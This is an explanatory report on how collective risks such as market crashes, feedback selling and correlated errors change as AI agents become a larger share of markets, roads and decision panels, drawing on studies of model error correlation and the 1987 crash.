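# How collective risks change as AI agents become a larger share of interacting populations

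## What it means for AI agents to be a share of a population

An AI agent is software that perceives a situation, decides what to do and acts for someone. Examples include trading programs, automated cars and assistants built on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most work alongside people in a shared environment, such as a road, a market or another limited resource, where what one participant does changes the conditions for the rest. The agent share is the fraction of participants that are AI agents, or the fraction of an activity, such as trading volume, that agents carry out. Traffic researchers call it the penetration rate. As the share rises, the outcome for the whole group can change by much more or much less than the share does, and an agent that performs well alone may do badly when there are many like it.

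An early example predates what people would now call AI. In the 1980s, large American investors adopted portfolio insurance, a formula that sold shares as prices fell to limit losses. This is a sensible rule for one fund among many. By October 1987, however, such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. Falling prices triggered sales, which pushed prices lower and triggered more sales. On 19 October, the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall portfolio insurance caused. But this loop could happen without any formula malfunctioning, because the protection depended on finding buyers and too many investors needed them at the same time.

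Collective risk is the chance that interactions among a group's members will harm the whole group or a system they share. It is broader than systemic risk, a term from finance that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reserves for harm to a large part of society. A traffic jam, for example, is a collective harm but not a systemic one. The paper defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and cannot be deduced from the parts themselves. If that is right, testing agents one at a time will miss it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) raises the more general concern that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although large numbers of them will soon interact with each other and with people.

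### How risk can change as the share rises

Sometimes the risk is proportional to AI agents' share of the population. If every automated car has the same small chance of stalling in its lane, whatever the other cars do, then twice as many automated cars will cause about twice as many stalls. A city could therefore estimate the risk from a larger number of automated cars by running a small trial and scaling up the result.

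When a harm takes two AI agents to produce, the risk grows faster than the agents' share of the population. Suppose two automated cars sometimes get stuck at a narrow junction because each waits for the other, while a human driver in either car would have waved the other through. If cars meet at random and 10% of them are automated, only 1% of meetings involve two automated cars. At a share of 20% the figure is 4%, and at 50% it is 25%. Deadlocks might therefore never occur in a trial with few automated cars.

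Risk can also follow a U-shaped curve, falling before it rises. Imagine that a crash leaves a motorway able to carry 60 of every 100 approaching cars, while a side road has room for the other 40. A navigation service directs all its users to the side road. With no users, 40 cars wait on the motorway. When 40% of cars use the service, none wait. At 80%, 40 cars wait again, now on the side road, and if every car uses the service, 60 wait there.

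The message in this example is a shared signal, information that many agents receive at once, such as a forecast, a price or a news item. The users also react to it in the same way. Homogeneity is the degree to which agents respond alike to the same situation, for instance because they run on the same model. Both matter as much as the agents' share of the population, because if the service sent only 40 of every 100 cars to the side road, the queue would not come back however many drivers used the service.

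An abrupt change is the hardest of these to foresee. In a version of the 1987 selling loop with invented numbers, bad news lowers prices by 1%, and the insured funds respond by selling enough to lower them by another 0.5%. That fall leads to a further 0.25%, and so on, until the total reaches 2%. If the insured funds' share of the market doubles, each 1% fall leads to another 1% fall, and the selling stops only when the funds run out of shares, new buyers appear or the exchange closes. The critical share is the agent share at which the behaviour of the whole system changes abruptly or in kind, and in this example it is twice the starting share. The total fall grows steeply as the agent share approaches that level. The same bad news ends in a fall of 10% at 90% of the critical share, and 20% at 95%.

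Kohli derives a critical share of this sort for a market where each sale moves the price in proportion to its size. Real prices seem to move less than proportionally in response to large orders, and Kohli builds this into a full simulation of AI agents managing many clients' savings. The result fits none of the shapes above. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading, taking the size exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. This fall grew from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. A fifteenfold increase in share produced about three and a half times the loss, and no critical share appeared in that range. But most of this flattening follows from the assumption about prices, since Kohli's own theory predicts a curve close to a square root. A market's depth is therefore worth checking before reading much into its agent share.

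### What a share counts

A figure for the agent share can count participants, the volume of what they do, or how much of the fastest activity is theirs. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) has unusually good data on this for Japan, where firms that trade at very high speed must register. Only 55 firms were on the register at the end of June 2025. Their share of activity in the first half of that year depended heavily on the measure:

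| High-speed traders' share of | Tokyo Stock Exchange (shares) | Osaka Exchange (futures and options) |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | about 75% | about 99% |
| Cancelled orders | about 85% | about 99% |
| Executed orders | 30–40% | about 65% |
| Value traded | about 35% | 35–50% |

High-speed traders dominate the first two rows but not the last two because they place and withdraw many orders that never lead to a trade. Which row to use depends on the harm. Orders are the natural count for an exchange worried about overloaded computers. Value is a better measure for someone worried about a wave of selling, though a six-month average may not describe the minutes in which the wave happens.

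Speed makes the agent share harder to express as one number. In Tokyo, high-speed traders placed 80–90% of the orders that must trade immediately or lapse, but only 1–2% of market orders, which accept whatever price is available. In the first few milliseconds after a news item, before any person could react, agents make close to 100% of new decisions on any exchange, whatever their daily share.

Some evidence suggests that agents' speed matters separately from their share of the market. Kohli ran two versions of a simulation in which agents had the same opinions and the same market share. In one, they checked every client's portfolio daily and traded immediately. In the other, they reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Agent-driven losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large in the fast version, depending on the agents' share. These estimates are rough (at a 5%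 share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79), but the direction is what one would expect if staggering keeps agents from selling on the same day.

### How large the share is now

Fully automated cars are still rare. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. That is far below 1% of the hundreds of millions of vehicles registered in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The November count comes from a recall of the entire fleet, after some of the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall illustrates the risk of a homogeneous fleet, in which a fault in how one car drives is likely to be a fault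 in all of them.

National figures also don't show where the cars are. Robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities, so their share on a particular street at a particular hour can be many times higher than their national share. The choice of measure matters too. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator to show that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3%. No rider was aboard for 47.9% of those miles. Measured by rides, Waymo's presence shrank slightly, but other drivers met more of its cars. Fleet counts also leave out ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keep their distance from the car ahead and may affect traffic flow long before driverless cars are common.

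Automated programs already do a large share of the trading in big financial markets. High-frequency trading, the fastest kind, makes up just over half of share trading in the United States and 24–43% in Europe, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* (undated). On India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for about 54% of the value of ordinary share trades by the end of February 2025, according to a Business Standard editorial. People had traded most of the value in that segment until the 2023–24 financial year, but algorithms had led in derivatives for much longer. The Indian figure is not strictly comparable with the other two, because algorithmic trading also includes slower programs, such as those that split up a pension fund's order. None of these figures shows how many of the programs learn from data and how many follow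 fixed rules. Japanese figures don't show this either, because they sort traders by speed and strategy and not by type of software. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, did refer in February 2026 to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

Consumers have started to delegate to AI too, though the evidence here comes from surveys. In *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), a survey across 23 markets by the consultancy EY, 16% of people said they had used AI that acted on their behalf in the past six months. The survey also found that 10% had used AI agents to buy products and 11% had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases. It counts a person who did this once the same as one who does it every day, so agents could make far fewer than 10% of purchases. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as AI acting without them.

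### Advising and acting

Surveys of investors produce much higher figures when the questions are about advice. In a global survey covered by InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions*, 49% of respondents had used AI to help with saving or investing, but only 11% let it manage their finances with little or no human input. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. Much of this use does not extend to making trades. Among the AI users in an HSBC survey, described in InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*, 51% relied on it for research and analysis and 40% for help developing strategies.

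The agent share includes only AI that acts. When a chatbot recommends a stock, a person still has to place the order, and people delay, forget or decide against it, which spreads their reactions out over time. But this distinction is less firm than it looks, because advice can be a shared signal. Wu, a researcher at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong who studies what investors ask chatbots about stocks, sees the answers mainly as an echo of existing market sentiment. Wu also warns that users who trust the answers might act on them, and that their collective interest could push a price up. A market with a low agent share could therefore still have a good deal of AI-driven homogeneity, even though people place the trades. Counting the 62% as agents will overstate how fast such a market can move, but leaving them out altogether may obscure why so many people in it want to buy the same thing.

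### Why much of the evidence comes from older systems

Agents built on language models are new, and few shared systems have had enough of them for long enough to compare a low share with a high one. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in February 2025 that most of the dynamics it was concerned about had not yet emerged. At the end of that year, Darius and colleagues still described research on the systemic risks of interacting AI as just beginning. By contrast, exchanges have decades of trading records, including several flash crashes (very fast, large price falls that mostly reverse within minutes or hours), and traffic engineers can put a known number of automated cars on a track. Researchers studying language models have mostly had to rely on simulations and laboratory groups.

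The older systems are a useful guide to feedback, because a forced sale moves a price in the same way whatever software ordered it, but they are a weaker guide to what triggers the agents' actions. A conventional trading program reacts to a limited set of inputs, mostly numbers, under rules that its owner wrote or at least tested for that task. A language model can react to almost any text, so many agents may respond to the same rumour or planted web page. Agents can also exchange messages, which might help them take turns but might also spread errors among them. Rival trading firms have good reason to build different programs, whereas many assistants run on models from the same few providers.

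Trading firms also operate under different conditions from a household's shopping assistant. They work under supervision, trade on exchanges that can halt trading, and risk their own money. The assistant has no comparable constraints, although it also handles much smaller sums. Simulations avoid some of these mismatches because a researcher can put actual language models into an artificial market and set their share of the participants. But the researcher also chooses how the market responds, and that choice can largely determine the result, as with Kohli's square-root curve.

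## How alike AI agents are, and why averaging cannot remove shared errors

When a thousand investors each misjudge the value of a share, the price may barely move, because some guess too high and others too low, so their orders mostly offset each other. This happens only if the mistakes have unrelated causes. If all thousand have read the same misleading article, they err in the same direction, and adding another thousand readers of that article doesn't reduce the shared error.

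AI agents that run on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text, may resemble those readers. Researchers can measure how correlated these agents' actions are, then use a short formula to calculate how much of their error remains after averaging.

### The variance of an average action

Suppose that N agents act at the same time, each choosing how much to buy or sell. The variance of one agent's action, σ², is its average squared distance from that agent's mean action. The correlation between two agents' actions, ρ, is 0 if they act independently and 1 if their actions always rise and fall together in exact proportion. To keep the algebra simple, every agent has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation.

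The variance of a sum has two ingredients: each agent's own variance, and a covariance for every ordered pair of agents, which here equals ρσ². There are N agents and N(N−1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by N and therefore its variance by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term comes from variation specific to each agent, and it shrinks as the group grows. The second term, ρσ², does not depend on N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call it a floor because adding agents cannot push the variance below it. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.48, the variance of the average is about 0.53 for ten agents and about 0.48 for a million.

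The effective number of decision makers expresses the same fact as a headcount. It is how many independent decision makers would produce the same variation in the group's average action. Since n independent ones would produce a variance of σ²/n, setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives:

Effective number of decision makers = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

In a large group, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ. The average of a million agents with a correlation of 0.48 varies about as much as the average of two independent ones. Even a ρ of 0.01 limits the effective number to 100, however large the group is.

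### A rising share of correlated agents

In a mixed population, only some participants share the AI agents' errors. The author's calculation considers N = 1,000 traders, whose actions each have a variance of 1. A share s of them are AI agents with a mutual correlation of ρ = 0.48, and the rest act independently. The variance of the average action is then about 1/N + s²ρ. The share is squared because shared movement requires a pair of AI agents, as with the two automated cars stuck at a junction.

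| AI share of traders | Variance of the average, relative to no AI | Effective number of decision makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 959 |
| 5% | 2.2 times | 460 |
| 10% | about 6 times | 174 |
| 20% | 20 times | 50 |
| 50% | 121 times | 8 |
| 100% | 481 times | 2 |

The shared part of the variance overtakes the independent part at an AI share of about 4.6%. Well above that level, doubling the AI share roughly quadruples the variance. The 4.6% is not a critical share, because the variance rises smoothly and the group never starts to behave differently in kind. The crossover share equals 1/√(Nρ), so it depends on the number of traders and would be about 0.14% among a million.

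### Correlation among models asked to trade

The figure of 0.48 comes from an experiment in which Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. Any competent trader buys when the price is below the value, so agreement on that is not evidence of a shared error. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

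More capable models were more alike. Two factors together explained 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs of models: their average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether they shared a provider. Only the score was statistically significant. A ranking based on users' votes gave a similar result. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance, because the variance is 0.021 for a single model and cannot fall below 0.010.

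This is a rough estimate. What remained after the subtraction included the models' responses to trends, volatility and analysts' views as well as their errors, and two models that both read an analyst's note correctly should respond alike without sharing an error. Averaging five answers also filters out randomness that would make individual agents less similar in use. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they carry less information than 21 independent observations would.

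A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor, which is ρ multiplied by σ², because a better model may behave less erratically and so have a lower σ². Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report one floor for the whole panel, so their experiment doesn't show whether stronger models have a higher one. Shared behaviour also isn't always harmful. In the simulated market they built afterwards, it helped prices when the agents' common information was accurate and hurt them when it was misleading.

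### Shared errors on other tasks

The link between capability and similarity also appears outside finance, in much larger samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of less accurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

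This could mean that models become more alike as they improve, but it could also result from the kinds of questions that strong models still get wrong. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors fall mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Strong models would then agree on wrong answers without having much else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure treats all wrong answers the same even though some are closer to correct than others.

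A majority vote among models cannot correct an error that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

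In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. (Saurabh Kohli, who built the simulation of AI agents managing clients' savings, is a different researcher.) For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models had about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one.

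Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in a different order and making the models' answers more random all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, perhaps because they then made the same mistakes in reasoning. These changes applied to all nine models at once, so they don't show what would happen if each model received a different prompt, which is closer to how people's own assistants work.

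The effective number also depends only on correlations between pairs, so two groups with the same effective number could differ a good deal in how often all their members fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on how the errors line up. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The count is small, 17 problems out of 330, and the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

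### People are correlated too

The steep rise in the 1,000-trader example assumes that people act independently, which is almost certainly false because they read the same news and share biases. Guneet Kohli estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of human judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the language models on the same three datasets. The human estimate is approximate because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers, without following individual people. It implies a correlation between people of roughly 0.08 to 0.17 on these tasks.

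Suppose instead that people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another and are unrelated to the AI agents' errors. The first AI agents then make the group more stable, because they dilute the errors that people share. By the author's calculation, the variance falls by about 17% as the AI share rises to 17%, and returns to its starting level at a share of about 34%. At 50%, it is 1.4 times the starting level, instead of 121 times. The same U-shaped pattern therefore appears without any feedback or congestion.

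The dip in variance disappears if AI agents are as correlated with people as people are with each other, which is plausible because the models learned from human writing. The variance then rises from the start and nearly doubles by the time AI agents make up half the population. In both versions, a population of only AI agents has about 4.8 times the variance of a population of only people. The correlation between AI agents and people therefore strongly affects the variance at low and middle shares of AI agents, but panels of only models cannot measure it.

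### How much a choice of providers helps

Using models from more companies would help if models from different companies made different mistakes. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but their test could easily have missed one. The eight models they list for the panel experiments come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues, who studied far more models, found that coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in the other, after accounting for accuracy.

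Other studies also find a difference, usually a modest one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 models whose internals can be inspected. They used simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, then compared the classifiers' errors.

| Study and task | Error correlation, same provider or family | Error correlation, different ones |
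|---|---|---|
| Chen: mixed maths, science and knowledge questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Guneet Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: true and false claims, internal readings | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Some pairs of models from rival companies are much more alike than average. The three most similar pairs in Guneet Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60.

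Saurabh Kohli calculates what provider diversity could achieve for AI agents that manage people's savings. The calculation divides the variation in agents' opinions into three parts. A fraction h is personal to each client. Of the remainder, a fraction ρₓ is common to all models, and the rest is specific to a provider. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then:

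ρ = (1−h) × [ρₓ + (1−ρₓ)H]

In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, according to data from the analytics firm StatCounter that Saurabh Kohli cites. These data give an H of 0.66. With ρₓ at 0.48, the value from the trading panel, and h at 0.4, the effective number is about 2.0 however many clients there are. Business spending on models is less concentrated, with three providers receiving 88% of it, and the effective number there is 2.7. Even with so many providers that two clients almost never shared one, it would rise only to 3.5. These numbers describe opinions, and in Kohli's simulation similar opinions crowded clients into the same stocks without making market-wide selling worse.

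The weak point is h, because its value of 0.4 is assumed, not measured. With everything else at the consumer figures, the formula gives an effective number of 1.5 if h is 0.2 and 12 if h is 0.9. Over that range, which Saurabh Kohli explores in other simulations, personal context matters far more than the number of providers.

### From a panel of models to agents in use

Most studies of similarity send every model the same bare prompt, but an assistant in use may have access to its user's past conversations, holdings and plans. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) tested whether such context changes the answers. It had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste a set of questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the underlying models with no user history. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time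 without user history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Answers from users' accounts were also more varied on all eight other recommendation questions.

That large difference is a good reason not to apply a correlation from a panel directly to agents in use. But fixed differences in what agents favour don't reduce ρ, which depends on whether their actions change together from one situation to the next. One person's assistant may always favour Tesla and another's Patagonia, yet both may recommend selling on the morning of a bad headline. Estimating h would mean putting the same users' accounts through many scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did with bare models.

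Evidence also suggests that language models don't fully reproduce the differences between people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared real users with users simulated by language models. For every model, the simulated users differed less from one another, relative to the variation in each one's own behaviour, than real users did. An assistant that acts for someone has a different job from a simulator, but if it guesses what its owner wants, it may also treat people as more alike than they are.

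Some measurements of similarity are probably too high for another reason. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known study that found very similar answers to open-ended requests across models. They argue that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, since the study's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. They leave open whether some real similarity remains. Their criticism applies less to the studies of wrong answers, where random choice among the options gives a clearer baseline.

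The tools and circumstances around a model can make agents behave more or less alike. In the market simulation by Ross and colleagues, the main source of common behaviour that did not depend on the model was the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. Real investors start with different holdings, which should spread those times out. But agents running on different models may look up information in the same places, a source of correlation that Saurabh Kohli mentions but does not model. Two assistants from rival companies that retrieve the same false report could act more alike than two copies of one model that read different reports.

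### When a more accurate shared algorithm makes decisions worse

People usually worry that an algorithm many people rely on will fail for all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a failure, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. "Monoculture" is an analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field holds the same variety.

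In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks the best of three candidates last. If both firms use it, neither will hire that person. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have another chance to catch the mistake.

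Because the algorithm is more accurate, each firm may still do better by choosing it, whatever the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally adopt the algorithm and end up worse off than if they had kept their human evaluators. This happens when the algorithm's advantage in accuracy is fairly small. A large enough advantage outweighs the loss of a second opinion.

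The harm in their examples is small. With three candidates and a common assumption about errors, the total quality of hires is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm chooses its advice in its own interest, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources of advice. This holds if every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A systematically biased source can violate this condition, and the loss can then be larger. Even when the condition holds, the theorem allows a loss of up to half,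 so it does not show that typical losses are small.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with real résumés and language models in a simulated job market. When 20 firms used different models and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%, although some of the applicants who got no interviews may simply have been unsuitable. In a version where each firm could hire one person, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made their best hires when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the loss of variety. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, on average, when all firms used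 one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

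## Mathematical models of feedback and critical shares

When AI agents make similar errors, they push a price in the same direction. The correlation between their errors measures the strength of their combined push in one round of decisions, but agents that watch the price then react to the movement they caused. Mathematical models show several ways that this feedback, unlike correlation alone, can create a critical share.

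### Loop gain in a falling market

Loop gain is the size of the further movement that one unit of movement causes through agents' reactions. In the simplified 1987 selling loop, each fall led to another half as large, so the loop gain, written κ, was 0.5. If Δp₀ is the first fall, the total is:

Total move = Δp₀ × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …) = Δp₀ / (1 − κ)

This sum has a limit only if κ is below 1, because at 1 or above each fall is at least as large as the one before.

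Saurabh Kohli works out κ for agents that follow a rule like portfolio insurance. A client chooses a floor for her wealth, and the agent holds shares worth a fixed multiple, m, of her wealth above that floor. If she has $100, a floor of $80 and a multiple of 3, the agent holds $60 in shares. A 10% fall in share prices then reduces her shares to $54 and her wealth to $94. She is now $14 above the floor, so the agent sells $12 of shares to bring her holding down to $42.

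In general, the sale as a fraction of her wealth is the price fall multiplied by ε = (m − 1)e, where e is the fraction of her wealth that was in shares. Here ε is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The formula uses m − 1 because the fall has already shrunk the holding by $6, and using m instead would overstate this sale by half.

To go from one client to the market, let α be the agents' share of the market and π the fraction of agent-managed wealth that follows the rule. Let D be the market's depth and λ the sensitivity of the price to sales, so that selling an amount Q, measured as a fraction of the market, lowers the price by λQ/D. A 1% fall then triggers sales worth πεα% of the market, and these lower the price again:

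κ = πελα / D

The critical share, α*, is the value of α at which κ equals 1:

α* = D / (πελ)

The critical share therefore depends on both the agents' behavior and the market's depth. It halves if twice as many of the agents follow the rule, if they sell twice as much after each fall, or if buyers withdraw and the market's depth halves. A share that is safe in a calm week could exceed the critical level in a panic.

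The derivation assumes that rounds of selling follow each other faster than the price can recover, and that the price moves in proportion to the amount sold. The table shows how much the results depend on the second assumption. Its last column replaces proportional price impact with a square-root law, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. In the proportional case, κ is 0.5 at an agent share of 10%. Both versions double an initial 1% fall at that share, which makes them comparable.

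| Agent share | κ with proportional impact | Total fall, proportional impact | Total fall, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 19% | 0.95 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1 | unbounded | 2.6% |
| 40% | 2 | unbounded | 3.7% |
| 100% | 5 | unbounded | 6.9% |

With proportional impact and an agent share of 25%, κ is 1.25, and the initial 1% grows to 33% after ten rounds. Measurement errors matter much more near the critical share. The amplification is between 1.8 and 2.2 times if κ is known to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, but between 6.7 and 20 times if κ is known to lie between 0.85 and 0.95.

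The square-root column has no critical share. If x is the total fall in percent and sales are proportional to αx, then x = 1 + 2.24√(αx). The right side grows only with the square root of x, so the two sides are equal at some finite fall for any agent share. The loop gain can still exceed 1 while sales are small, because the first sales move the price the most. It then drops as sales accumulate, and the selling dies out.

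Kohli's full simulation suggests that loop gain might be low even with proportional impact. In a version where every agent followed an automatic risk rule, the agent-driven fall in the worst 1% of five-day periods grew from 3.1% at an agent share of 5% to 10.5% at 20%. The estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to any movement. Most of the increase must therefore have come from more agents selling at once, rather than from sales triggering further sales. However, the estimate is for an average day, and the gain rises with volatility.

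A square-root law of price impact doesn't guarantee stability. In one robustness check, Kohli assumed that buyers retreat when markets are volatile, which multiplied the price impact of each sale by up to three. One of three simulated economies then collapsed, at an agent share of only 5%. None collapsed when the multiplier was capped at two. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely a collapse is, but they show that a loss of buyers can destabilize a market even when price impact grows more slowly than sale size.

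### Sales that other investors mistake for news

In the proportional example, κ reaches 0.5 at a 10% share only if the market is very shallow. If half the agents follow the rule and ε is 1.2, selling 1% of the market must lower the price by about 8%. Whether that is plausible depends on why buyers want a discount. Gennotte and Leland modeled this in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) to explain how a fairly small amount of automatic selling could have caused a large part of the 1987 crash.

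In *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government's Foresight programme, Leland describes a puzzle about the 1987 stock market crash. On the day of the crash, portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of shares, less than 0.2% of the market, and prices fell by more than 20%. In a traditional model, investors' expectations of a share's future value do not depend on its current price, so a lower price makes the share a better bargain. Under reasonable assumptions, a 1% discount would raise demand by about 17%, so a price fall of about 0.012% would be enough to absorb the insurers' sales. If those sales caused the whole crash, a 1% discount raised demand by only 0.01%.

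These two figures, known as price elasticities of demand, imply very different critical shares. With the same ε and half the agents following the rule, Kohli's formula gives a critical share of 1.7% for an elasticity of 0.01. For an elasticity of 17, it gives about 2,800%, which no population can reach. The elasticity of 0.01 is probably too low, because it was calculated as if the insurers caused the entire fall.

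Gennotte and Leland's explanation is that investors learn from prices. Some investors know things about companies that others don't, and when they sell, the price falls, so everyone else is right to treat a falling price as a hint of bad news. But trading is anonymous, so other investors can't tell a sale required by a formula from a sale by someone with bad news. Potential buyers lower their estimate of what the shares are worth and hold back, which makes the price fall further and triggers more automatic sales.

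What other investors know about the automatic sellers therefore matters as much as how many there are. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) reports the model's results for a market in which portfolio insurance covers 5% of shares. Prices can fall by 30% if other investors are completely unaware of the insurers' plans, but by about 1% if they are fully informed. For AI agents, the relevant share is thus the share of agents that sell for reasons unrelated to news and that other traders cannot identify. This would include an agent that sells because its client has reached a loss limit, but not one that sells because it has correctly understood a profit warning.

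Ozsoylev (2007), in *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*, gives a simplified version in which the source of the jump is easier to see. Let p be the price and h(p) the amount that automatic sellers supply, which increases as p falls. The price must satisfy:

p + A × h(p) = a value set by other investors' information and by random trades

A is the fall in price needed to persuade other investors to hold one more share. It is larger when they are more averse to risk or less certain of what the share is worth. If automatic selling responds only weakly to the price, the left side rises steadily with p and exactly one price fits. If a one-unit fall in price makes automatic sellers offer more than 1/A extra shares, the left side decreases as p rises over some range of prices. Several prices may then fit the same information, and the price can jump from a high one to a low one, which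 is how Gennotte and Leland define a crash. The requirement that automatic sellers offer more than 1/A extra shares is equivalent to a loop gain above 1, with A in place of λ/D.

In Ozsoylev's model, the feedback loop arises even though everyone knows how much the automatic sellers will supply at each price. When other investors misunderstand this selling, they become much less willing to buy, which is why Gennotte and Leland find that crashes are possible even when few investors use automatic selling strategies.

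*Hedging and market crashes*, a set of university lecture slides by Krause, explains that once the price has jumped down to the lower level, withdrawing the bad news does not bring the old price back. Small improvements in the news raise the price only slightly, and it takes much better news to return it to the upper level. The share of agents could also be above the critical level for months without any sign of trouble, until a minor piece of news sets off the jump.

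The evidence for this model is suggestive. Exactly a year after the 1987 crash, the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in one telephone company in a day, four times what the portfolio insurers had sold, and the price hardly moved. Leland points out that everyone knew the government was selling to privatise the company. But the government had also announced the sale in advance, and the sale did not grow as the price fell, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of buyers' beliefs. Leland also notes that prices took months to recover after the crash, whereas a shortage of ready buyers alone should have ended within days. A slow recovery would also fit the view that shares had been overpriced before the crash. Leland had a stake in the question because his own firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, was the largest portfolio insurer, although his account does hold the strategy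 partly responsible for the crash.

### Crowding in the minority game

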